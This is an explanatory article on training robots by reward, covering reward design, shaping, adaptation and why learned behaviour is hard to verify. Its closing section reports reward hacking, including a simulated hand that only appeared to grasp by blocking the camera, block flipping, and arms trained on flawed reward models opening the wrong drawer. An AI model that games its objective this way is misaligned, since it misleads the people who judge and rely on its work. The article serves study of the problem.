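# Training robots by reward: how they adapt, and why their behaviour is hard to predict and verify

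## What it means for a robot to learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. In robotics, the machine may be an arm, a wheeled base or a four-legged walker. The score is a single number, given after an action or at the end of an attempt, that is positive for a good outcome and negative for a bad one. Nobody supplies the correct movements. Instead, the robot tries different actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the rule for choosing them so that later attempts score higher. Researchers were training robots this way by the beginning of the 1990s, and current ones fold laundry and make espresso.

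The method appeals to engineers because many tasks are easier to score than to describe. Someone who could never write out the joint movements that fold a shirt can still tell a folded shirt from a crumpled one. But because nobody wrote the resulting behaviour, nobody can look up in a program what the robot will do in a new situation.

### The loop and its vocabulary

In each cycle, the robot reads its sensors, its control rule converts the readings into a command, and its motors carry out the command. The gripper might close on a cup, for example, or miss it. A scoring program or a person watching then supplies one number, the reward, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the rule slightly. Some algorithms adjust the rule at every step, while others do so only after a batch of attempts.

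*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of robot arms that the company Physical Intelligence trained to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make coffee. The robot's *observation* consists of images from three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. Each *action* is a set of target joint angles and gripper commands, and the arms receive fifty actions a second. The robot's *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network, a mathematical function with several billion adjustable numbers called weights. Training the robot means changing those weights.

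An observation usually leaves something out. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a 2013 survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, uses the example of a robot that returns table-tennis balls. The positions and velocities of the ball and the robot's joints might include everything that affects what happens next, and such a complete description is called a *state*. Robots seldom have one, because their sensors are noisy and can give similar readings in very different situations.

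The *reward* is the number itself. Amin and colleagues use a simple one: −1 for every step, 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded, and a large negative number if it failed. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or time-out, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. If a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, folding a shirt in 60 seconds gives a return of about −3,000, and folding it in 50 seconds gives about −2,500. The second return is higher, so collecting more reward means finishing sooner.

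Many algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of +3 ten steps ahead adds about 1.05 to the return. With γ = 0.5, it adds about 0.003, which would barely affect training. Kober and colleagues warn that engineers have to tune γ by hand, that the choice often changes what kind of behaviour is optimal, and that low values produce short-sighted policies. Amin and colleagues leave out the discount.

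A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. For the laundry robot, this is minus the expected number of steps left before success, so it drops when the robot fumbles. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that situation. Suppose the value of a half-folded shirt is −1,000. Fifty steps later, the robot has collected −50 in reward and reached a position with a value of −900. The advantage of those fifty steps is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot has done in fifty steps what normally takes it a hundred. If a sleeve had slipped and the value had fallen to −1,100, the advantage would have been −150.

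### OBELIX and the pushing of boxes

An early robot shows the same loop in a form simple enough to follow by hand. In 1991 Mahadevan and Connell, at IBM, published *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot, OBELIX, was a three-wheeled base a foot across that had to push empty cartons around a cluttered laboratory. Eight sonar units each reported whether something was near (9 to 18 inches away) and whether something was far (18 to 30 inches). An infrared detector reported contact at the front, and a rise in motor current meant the robot was stuck. Together these gave 18 yes-or-no signals, with 262,144 possible combinations. The robot had five actions: go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

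Mahadevan and Connell divided the job among three modules, each with its own reward, and gave the modules a fixed order of priority. The table lists them from highest to lowest.

| Module | When it has control | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwedging | The robot is stalled, and for five steps afterwards | +1 for getting free and moving forward | −3 for staying stalled |
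| Pushing | The robot is pushing a box, and for five steps after losing it | +1 for moving forward in contact | −3 for losing contact |
| Finding | Neither of the others applies | +3 for moving forward with an object close in front | −1 for moving forward without one |

Mahadevan and Connell explain why they divided the task into modules in a companion paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, and a module with its own simple reward receives one more often. However, the finding module would earn its +3 reward for a wall close in front as readily as for a carton. Designing a reward that can be earned only by doing the intended thing is a separate problem.

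OBELIX learned by *Q-learning*, an algorithm from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. In its simplest form the algorithm keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state s and an action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and then choosing the highest-valued action at every later step. After each step the algorithm corrects the entry for what the robot has just done. Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, give the correction in current notation, and it can be taken in two steps. The first works out a target y from what has just happened, and the second moves the old entry part of the way towards that target:

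$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the robot's new state, and the "max" term is the highest table entry for s′ among all available actions b. The bracketed term is the error, the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the previous table entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error to correct.

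Take the pushing module, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy, and with invented table entries. A box sits centred against the front of the robot. The entry for going forward is 2.0, and the robot goes forward. It keeps contact, so r = +1, but the box has rotated a little to the left. In this new state the table holds 3.0 for a 22-degree left turn, 0.4 for going forward and less for the other turns. The correction is

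$$2.0 + 0.5\,[\,1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 - 2.0\,] = 2.0 + 0.5 \times 1.7 = 2.85$$

The estimate for going forward when the box is centred is now higher, partly because of the +1 and partly because more reward is likely from the state that followed. Since each update takes the next state into account, a reward late in a sequence raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it over many repetitions.

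Now suppose the robot goes forward again instead of turning. The box slips away, the reward is −3, and the best entry in the state that follows is 1.0:

$$0.4 + 0.5\,[\,-3 + 0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.4\,] = 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-2.5) = -0.85$$

The entry for going forward with an off-centre box has dropped well below the entry for turning left. The left-turn entry is still 3.0, whether or not that is accurate, because the robot did not try turning left.

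A learning run on OBELIX lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could encounter fewer than 1% of its possible sensor states. Mahadevan and Connell therefore applied each correction to similar states as well. One version of their program merged neighbouring sonar signals, which cut the 18 signals to nine. It then applied each correction to every state that differed only in minor ways, but never to states with a different contact or stall signal. A second version grouped states into clusters by statistical similarity.

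Both versions improved steadily at finding boxes and did much better than a robot acting at random, though a hand-written program still beat them. Over the three behaviours together, the learned results came close to the hand-written ones or exceeded them. Random action did surprisingly well at unwedging, since a stuck robot that thrashes about soon comes free. The researchers also tried a single module, rewarded +1 for pushing a box and 0 otherwise. The single module pushed boxes for 27 or 35 of the 2,000 steps, depending on the version, compared with 65 or 72 for the three modules.

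Mahadevan and Connell admitted that these numbers are small and attributed this partly to sonar, which detects cartons poorly. The experiment still showed that a physical robot could learn useful behaviour from a score in a short run. The researchers chose the three modules, ranked them and decided when each should take over, so the robot learned only which way to move once a module had control.

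### Reward compared with programming and demonstration

Ter and colleagues describe the conventional ways to build a controller, in which an engineer models the robot's mechanics, derives a control law and tunes it, often at length. Kober and colleagues add that optimal control gives strong guarantees about the result if the model is perfect, but that these guarantees often break down because real models and computations are approximate. Learning from reward uses measured experience and can work without a model, but it then lacks any assurance the model would have given.

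In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the robot learns to reproduce the actions. Each example shows the robot how to move in a particular situation. A small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow and is likely to err again. Kober and colleagues note that such errors provably compound. Amin and colleagues add that a policy trained only on demonstrations can at best perform as well as the demonstrations.

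A reward measures how well the robot did but doesn't show what it should have done, as the unchanged 3.0 in the worked example illustrates. To find out whether another action is better, the robot has to try it, which is called *exploration*. OBELIX took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Many exploratory trials turn out worse than what the robot already knew how to do, and on a physical machine a bad trial can mean a dropped cup or a broken wrist joint. But a robot that never explores keeps the first habit that earns a tolerable reward.

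Current practice mixes sources of teaching. Amin and colleagues start from demonstrations, let the robot practise under a reward, and have an expert take over by remote control when it gets into trouble. They found both the reward and the expert's interventions useful. The interventions corrected large mistakes but could not be relied on to improve subtler things such as overall speed.

### Three things called adaptation

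A robot that people call adaptive may have done all its learning before use. Engineers train its policy, then install it with its weights fixed, as a *frozen policy*. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, describe this sequence for a self-driving car, with training in simulation followed by controlled field tests in a physical vehicle. Amin and colleagues repeat the cycle. Their robot works for a while with fixed weights, then they train the policy on the robot's accumulated attempts and install the new version.

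A frozen policy can still adjust in use if it has a memory. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a controller for legged robots that takes a long stretch of its own recent history as input. When experimenters lock one of a quadruped's knees, the robot switches to walking on the other three legs within seconds, without any change to the network's weights. The memory also carries over from one attempt to the next. In one unstable configuration, the robot walked steadily on two legs only on the third trial. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports a smaller adjustment, in which a robot carrying an extra 5 kg keeps its feet on the ground longer and presses harder with them. Its controller estimates the properties of the robot's body as it walks and feeds the estimate to the walking policy. Handling objects requires the same ability. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026),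 a survey, cites a system that learns to whip an unfamiliar rope by retaining what happened on earlier tries, again with fixed weights.

The last possibility is that the weights themselves keep changing during use. OBELIX is an example, since its program had no point at which learning stopped. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes an intermediate case, RoboTTT, which rewrites some layers of its policy from the last 8,000 time steps of experience and discards the changes afterwards. The survey uses the term *continual learning* only for changes that persist.

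How a robot should be tested depends on which of these is meant. If the policy's weights are frozen and it has no memory, a test last week examined the same rule that is running today. If the weights are frozen but the policy has memory, the robot may respond differently to the same camera image depending on what happened a minute earlier, so the tests have to vary the history as well as the situation. If the weights change in use, the robot may no longer be running the policy that passed the test.

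### Predicting and verifying

To *predict* a robot's behaviour means to say what it will do in a given situation, while to *verify* it means to show that a stated property holds across a whole range of situations. OBELIX allows both, up to a point. In the version with nine signals and a table, one can stop the learning, switch off the random actions and read the robot's next move from a single row. One can also verify a property such as "when stalled, the robot never chooses to go forward". Nine signals give 512 states, and the stall signal is on in half of them, so a person could check all 256 relevant rows in an afternoon. A policy that takes in three camera images has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check this way.

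Even for OBELIX, the table alone cannot predict where a box will be a hundred steps later, because that also depends on the friction of the floor and the weight of the box, which the table does not include. The policy and the physical world form a *closed loop*, in which the outcome of each step becomes the input to the next. The properties that matter most to bystanders, such as never driving a box into someone's legs, depend on the whole loop, so checking the policy alone cannot establish them.

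An engineer may be able to predict a robot's behaviour but not verify it, or the reverse. If a mechanical governor keeps a robot below walking pace, an engineer can verify the speed limit without knowing where the robot will go. A simulation from one starting position predicts one episode but does not show what the robot will do from other positions. Good average performance has the same limitation. Vallor and Bekey argued that a trained network may statistically match or beat people at a task and still produce an output that nobody foresaw, a possibility they considered rare but practically impossible to remove. A long record of properly folded shirts is a sound basis for predicting the next one, but it is much weaker evidence that no shirt, in any position, will lead the robot to swing an arm into the person standing beside it.

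## Writing the reward

To train a robot by reward, a designer has to turn the task into a rule for assigning numerical rewards. That rule is the learning algorithm's only information about what the designer wants, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the rule does not affect training.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is *sparse* if it is zero at nearly every step, typically 1 on success and 0 otherwise. It is *dense* if most steps give some information, such as how much nearer the gripper has come to the cup. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds on a two-armed robot. The reward is sparse for plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack and (in simulation) putting a bowl on a plate. Every step earns 0 until an operator presses a button to signal that the task is complete. That step earns 1 and the episode ends.

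The task of laying a cloth on a target frame uses a dense reward, which the robot receives at every step. Software outlines the cloth and the target in the head camera's image and scores how well they align. The reward is the change in that score since the previous step. A trial counts as a success if the overlap (the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) exceeds 0.85 at any point.

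A sparse reward leaves little to get wrong because the designer only has to recognise success. But until the robot first succeeds, every attempt earns 0, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues' starting policy never hung the snack packet in 60 trials. They supplied about 20 episodes of human corrections before training, and an operator took over during training whenever the robot was about to fail.

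Delayed reward is another difficulty. The tasks last 900 to 1,800 steps. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the charger, so a reward of 1 after 900 steps adds only about 0.0001 to the return at the start. They used reward to train only the last, delicate phase of that task, and used a policy learned from demonstrations for the approach.

A dense reward avoids the long wait for feedback, but someone has to decide what counts as progress and measure it correctly. If the software mistakes a fold of the tablecloth for the cloth, the robot learns from an incorrect reward. *BEE* does not compare the two kinds of reward on the same task. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) describes a 2009 experiment by Tamosiunaite, Asfour and Wörgötter that did. An arm learning to reach a target learned fastest,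 and made the shortest movements, when it received a bonus for touching the target plus a distance-based reward whenever it moved closer. It did worse when it was rewarded only for touching the target.

Most dense rewards combine several terms, and how the designer combines them affects which behaviour is rewarded. The documentation for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from NVIDIA, gives the example of a small wheeled robot that should drive in a commanded direction. Its reward combines forward speed with alignment, which runs from 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction to −1 when it faces the opposite way. If the designer adds the two terms, a robot driving forward at 3 m/s in exactly the wrong direction still earns 3 − 1 = 2. If the designer multiplies them, that robot earns 3 × (−1) = −3. But a robot that faces the wrong way and reverses at 3 m/s then earns (−3) × (−1) = 3, so it may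 learn to drive backwards in the commanded direction.

### A walking reward, term by term

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, give a reward for teaching a humanoid to walk forward at 0.5 m/s. They tested it only in simulation, on models of two commercial robots, which learned to walk within 14 minutes' worth of experience. The natural thing to reward would be speed, but a humanoid cannot measure its own speed without a motion-capture system or a well-calibrated estimator. It does carry an inertial measurement unit, a sensor for acceleration and rotation, and Bohlinger and Peters built the reward from that sensor's readings. With their weights filled in, the reward at each step is

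$$r = \Delta t\,\bigl(10\,r_{\text{acc}} + 5\,r_{\text{hold}} + r_{\text{reg}}\bigr) - 2 \times [\text{fall}]$$

Here Δt is the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, and the bracket is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise.

The acceleration term gets the robot moving. A small program works out a goal acceleration g, never more than 0.75 m/s², that would bring the robot up to the required speed. With a for the measured acceleration, the term is

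$$r_{\text{acc}} = \frac{a\,(2g - a)}{0.75^2} = \frac{g^2 - (a-g)^2}{0.75^2}$$

The second form shows that the term is largest when a equals g. If the robot stands still, a = 0 and the term is 0. If the goal is 0.75 and the robot meets it, the term is 1, which adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the reward for that step. Accelerating at twice the goal makes the term 0 again, and accelerating backwards at 0.75 subtracts 0.6 from the reward. Because a walking body speeds up and slows down within every stride, Bohlinger and Peters smooth both accelerations over about a quarter of a second before comparing them.

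At a steady walk the acceleration averages zero, so this term has nothing more to give. The speed-holding term takes over:

$$r_{\text{hold}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\text{estimated speed} - \text{required speed})^2}{0.25 \times 0.5^2}\right)$$

The speed term is 1 at exactly the right speed, which adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to the reward per step. A robot walking at 0.4 m/s gets about 0.085, one at 0.25 m/s gets 0.037, and one that stands still gets 0.002. The remaining terms, grouped as r_reg, discourage turning, leaning, swinging the upper body and abrupt changes in command.

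The estimated speed comes from adding up acceleration readings, which have no error in the simulator. On a real robot the errors would accumulate, and Bohlinger and Peters expect the speed-holding term to work less well. A constant error of 0.02 m/s² would grow to 0.24 m/s over a 12-second episode. The robot could then receive nearly full reward while walking at half the commanded speed.

A robot that falls early in an episode loses more reward because the episode ends than it does from the fall penalty. The penalty is 2, which a robot walking correctly earns back in 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. That seems low for a crash that would wear the hardware and require a reset on a real machine. But a full episode has 600 steps and yields about 60 from the speed-holding term. A robot that falls after 100 steps has collected at most about 10 from that term, so it forgoes about 50 on top of the penalty.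 Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the forgone reward would be worth about 10 at the moment of the fall, five times the penalty.

This works because an ordinary step earns positive reward. The laundry robot trained by Amin and colleagues receives −1 per step, so its penalty for failure has to be large. If the penalty were only 100, a robot with 1,000 steps of folding left would get a higher return by throwing the shirt on the floor and ending the episode early.

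In a walking reward, a very large penalty for falling can make standing still a better choice than trying to walk. Standing still for a whole episode earns only 2 or 3 under the STRIDE weights. Suppose, to simplify, that each attempt at walking either succeeds and earns 60 or ends in an immediate fall. With a penalty of 2, trying to walk earns more on average than standing, even if the robot falls nine times in ten. If the penalty is 200, trying earns more only if the robot falls less than about 22% of the time, and a robot early in training falls far more often than that.

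### What negative reward does in practice

Designers often subtract reward for things they want a robot to avoid, assuming it will learn to avoid them sooner. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a simulated arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot. The arm had one shoulder joint and one elbow joint, and earned a reward of 10 when its hand came within 10 mm of a target. A "pain" signal switched on in the outer tenth of each joint's range and was strongest at the mechanical limit.

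The researchers compared four versions of the training. The first used the reward alone. The second subtracted a punishment of up to 0.1, calculated from the pain signal. The third left the reward unchanged and gave the policy the pain signal as an extra sensor reading. The fourth used both the punishment and the extra reading. An automated search chose the settings for each version, including the size of the punishment, and selected the smallest punishment available.

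Punishment made learning worse. The total positioning error over training was 44% higher than with reward alone, and the total pain signal, which the researchers treat as the potential for damage, was almost 50% higher. After training, the differences from reward alone were too small to be statistically reliable. The arm that received pain as a sensor reading did about as well as the reward-only arm during training, and by the end it had significantly less potential for damage than the punished arm.

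In a follow-up the same year, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, the group tried four formulas for the punishment, from an on-off penalty at the joint limit to two smooth curves. All four slowed learning, and final performance was again comparable. All except the on-off penalty also raised the potential for damage during training. In 2009, Tamosiunaite and her co-authors had instead found that punishment at the joint limits sped up learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this was a "lucky" case, because the earlier experiment used one starting position and target at a time, without a systematic search for good settings.

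The 2017 result also calls for caution, because the learning algorithm adjusted the policy only after an outcome that was better than expected. A punishment could therefore affect the policy only indirectly, through the value function. Algorithms that also learn directly from outcomes that are worse than expected may handle punishment better. Still, the experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to give the policy sensor data about anything the robot should avoid, since a penalty alone may not be enough.

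### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often keep a sparse reward for the task itself and add smaller rewards to guide the robot towards completing it, a practice called *reward shaping*. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure. The learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

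Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in lecture slides on reward shaping. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore yields +2 and a step back yields −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip until the episode ends. After enough round trips, the total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same flaw in a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. It touches the ball repeatedly and never shoots.

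Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a rough score for how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back forfeits it. To see what this does to the return, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

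$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

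As an example, take γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the number of steps to the goal, starting three steps away.

| Route | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |

The detour gains nothing from shaping, and it delays the reward for the task itself. The shaping gain is zero only because the formula includes the factor γ. With plain differences and γ = 0.99, moving up by 1 and back down would earn 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 each time.

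Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975 and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the guarantee to potentials that change during training.

The guarantee concerns the best policy and does not ensure that the robot finds it quickly or safely. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping amounts to giving the learner different initial estimates. With a table like OBELIX's, the designer could fill each row with its state's potential before training and get the same updates without any shaping reward. The learner therefore gets a head start if the potentials are good guesses, but has to unlearn them if they are poor.

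Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the difference on small simulated grids. Their learner had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, seeing only the squares around it. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in early training. This potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it was also 0 at death, because death ends the episode. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earned about +0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Death was never the best choice over the whole episode, but an untrained learner had not yet learned this. When progress earned a bonus and moving back brought no deduction, the learner failed to master the task in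 all 20 runs.

There is less evidence from robots. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid and found that the potential-based terms barely sped up learning. However, they were much less sensitive to changes in the weight given to them, which made the reward easier to tune. Some modern methods add a further complication by adapting the reward as the robot learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews these methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and finds that the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning is still unresolved.

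### Whether one number is enough

Every reward discussed so far ends up as a single number, which sets how much of one thing offsets another, even though the two may not be comparable. In STRIDE, the penalty for a fall equals the reward for 0.4 seconds of good walking. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues point out that adding rewards and punishments together also loses information, since a reward of 100 and a punishment of −90 give 10, the same as a reward of 10 with no punishment. They suspect that this ambiguity is why punishment slowed their arm down.

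Researchers disagree about how serious the limitation is. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. One example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would need perception, memory and fine movement to keep its score high. The proposal builds on what Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, the older idea that any goal can be described as maximising the sum of a single number received over time.

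Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks for which no such number exists, provided the reward may depend only on the current state and action. Precup and Singh were co-authors of this paper as well. One kind of task that fails is "always do the same thing, whichever it is". Imagine a delivery robot that alternates between two corridors and may pass people on the left or on the right, as long as it uses the same side in both. Write V(LR) for the return from keeping left in the first corridor and right in the second. The robot visits both corridors equally often whatever it does, so each return is a contribution from the first corridor plus a contribution from the second. It follows that

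$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

The designer wants LL and RR to tie for best, ahead of the two mixed policies. The left side of the equation would then have to be larger than the right, which is impossible, so no choice of rewards works. The designer can solve this by adding the side the robot last used to the state, then rewarding the robot for using that side again. For small, fully described environments, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

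Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver's group in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They argue for keeping the reward as a list of numbers, one for each objective, partly because a single number can hide unsafe trade-offs. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues study shaping for rewards of this kind in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

A known weakness of weighted sums supports Vamplew's side. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for gentleness, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. With weights that add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5. No weighting selects the compromise, even if it is the only policy acceptable for use near people. A single number can still favour the compromise if the designer uses another formula, such as the lower of the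 two scores, which gives the compromise 4 and the extremes 0. But the designer then has to compute the score over a whole episode and can no longer add up a reward for each step.

For most robot tasks, the counterexamples matter less than how the reward weighs one outcome against another. If the penalty for hitting a person is finite, a large enough reward for something else can outweigh it. A requirement that should never be traded away belongs in a separate limit on the robot's actions.

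### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and had it write reward functions as code. The system trained a policy with each candidate reward and scored the result. It then gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each term in the best candidate had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote a new batch. Each search ran for five rounds of sixteen candidates. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

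The comparison somewhat favours *Eureka*, because the system selected its candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. The language model wrote the dense reward, but a person still had to define success by supplying that score.

Other projects divided the work differently. In *Language to Rewards* (2023), the model sets the terms and weights of a reward, and a conventional optimiser finds the movements. In *Text2Reward* (2024), the model writes complete dense rewards and revises them after human feedback. *DrEureka* (2024), a successor to *Eureka*, also had the model choose how to vary the simulation during training. The resulting policy enabled a real four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball. The prompt included an explicit request for safe behaviour, because a reward that works well in simulation can produce movements that would break a real robot.

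Rewards written this way usually lack the guarantee of Ng and his co-authors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own generated rewards need not follow the potential formula and may include extras such as a penalty for standing still. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which behaviour is best. A bonus repeated at every step is riskier, because the robot may collect more reward by delaying the end of the task.

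One response is to use the model only for the potential, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets this estimate from a model that interprets images and text, then turns it into a reward with the standard formula. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does the same with a model trained to estimate progress in handling objects. As long as the task reward is sound and final states have a potential of zero, errors in the estimate can slow training but cannot change which policy is best.

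## Checking whether the robot exploits its reward

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which helps only if the task reward is highest for the right policy. If it isn't, training can produce a robot that scores well and fails the task. Researchers call this *reward exploitation*, or reward hacking. The learning algorithm can find a flaw in the reward without understanding it, and it reinforces high-reward behaviour in the same way whether that behaviour exploits a flaw or makes real progress.

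The flaw may lie in the reward rule, in the person or sensor that applies it, or in the simulator. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites a 2017 example of a faulty rule. A robot had to stack blocks, and its reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face, so it could earn the reward by flipping the block over. The height was measured correctly, but a raised bottom face did not mean the block was stacked. A correct rule can still fail if the person or sensor misreads what happened, or if the rewarded event could only happen in a simulator.

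Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the repair depends on where the flaw is. If the reward is faulty, the designer has to write a new one, and if the environment is faulty, the designer has to fix a bug or add a constraint that had been left unstated. They add that the boundary between reward flaws and environment flaws is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

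### Cases from simulation

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. One of the best known concerns a simulated robot hand from 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object, and the software learned a reward from their choices. The policy trained on this reward learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where, in the words of the team that trained it, "it only appeared to be grasping it". The people wanted a real grasp but couldn't judge depth from a single camera view. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

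Batra and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to find as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value of zero was impossible, since a walker has to put its feet down. Walking simulations normally end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. When the researchers removed this limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. The limit was meant to save computing time and steady the learning, but it had also been forcing the humanoid to stay upright.

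The account compares this with a six-legged robot from 2015. In simulation, an evolutionary search, which varies and selects whole controllers, found a gait in which the robot turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Evolutionary search works differently from reinforcement learning, so the problem is not specific to one kind of algorithm.

### Reward models and physical robots

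The only loss in these cases was computing time. Recent work has also found exploitation on real robot arms, mostly where a neural network supplies the reward. Such a *reward model* takes in camera images and a written instruction and returns a score. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. The model gave the top score of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still held above the towel it belonged on. It gave only 2 to an attempt that successfully opened a drawer.

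Errors like these can change what a robot learns. *Robometer* (2026) introduced a reward model of the same name and compared it with RoboReward's model by training a physical arm with each. On a single-stage task, the starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. Training with Robometer raised this to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the success rate reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 85% and 55% represent 17 and 11 successes.

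Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, rewarding them with either Robometer's score or the simulator's record of how far the drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
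|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer led to nearly three times as many wrong-drawer failures as training with the simulator's reward. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is clearer that these failures increased than by how much.

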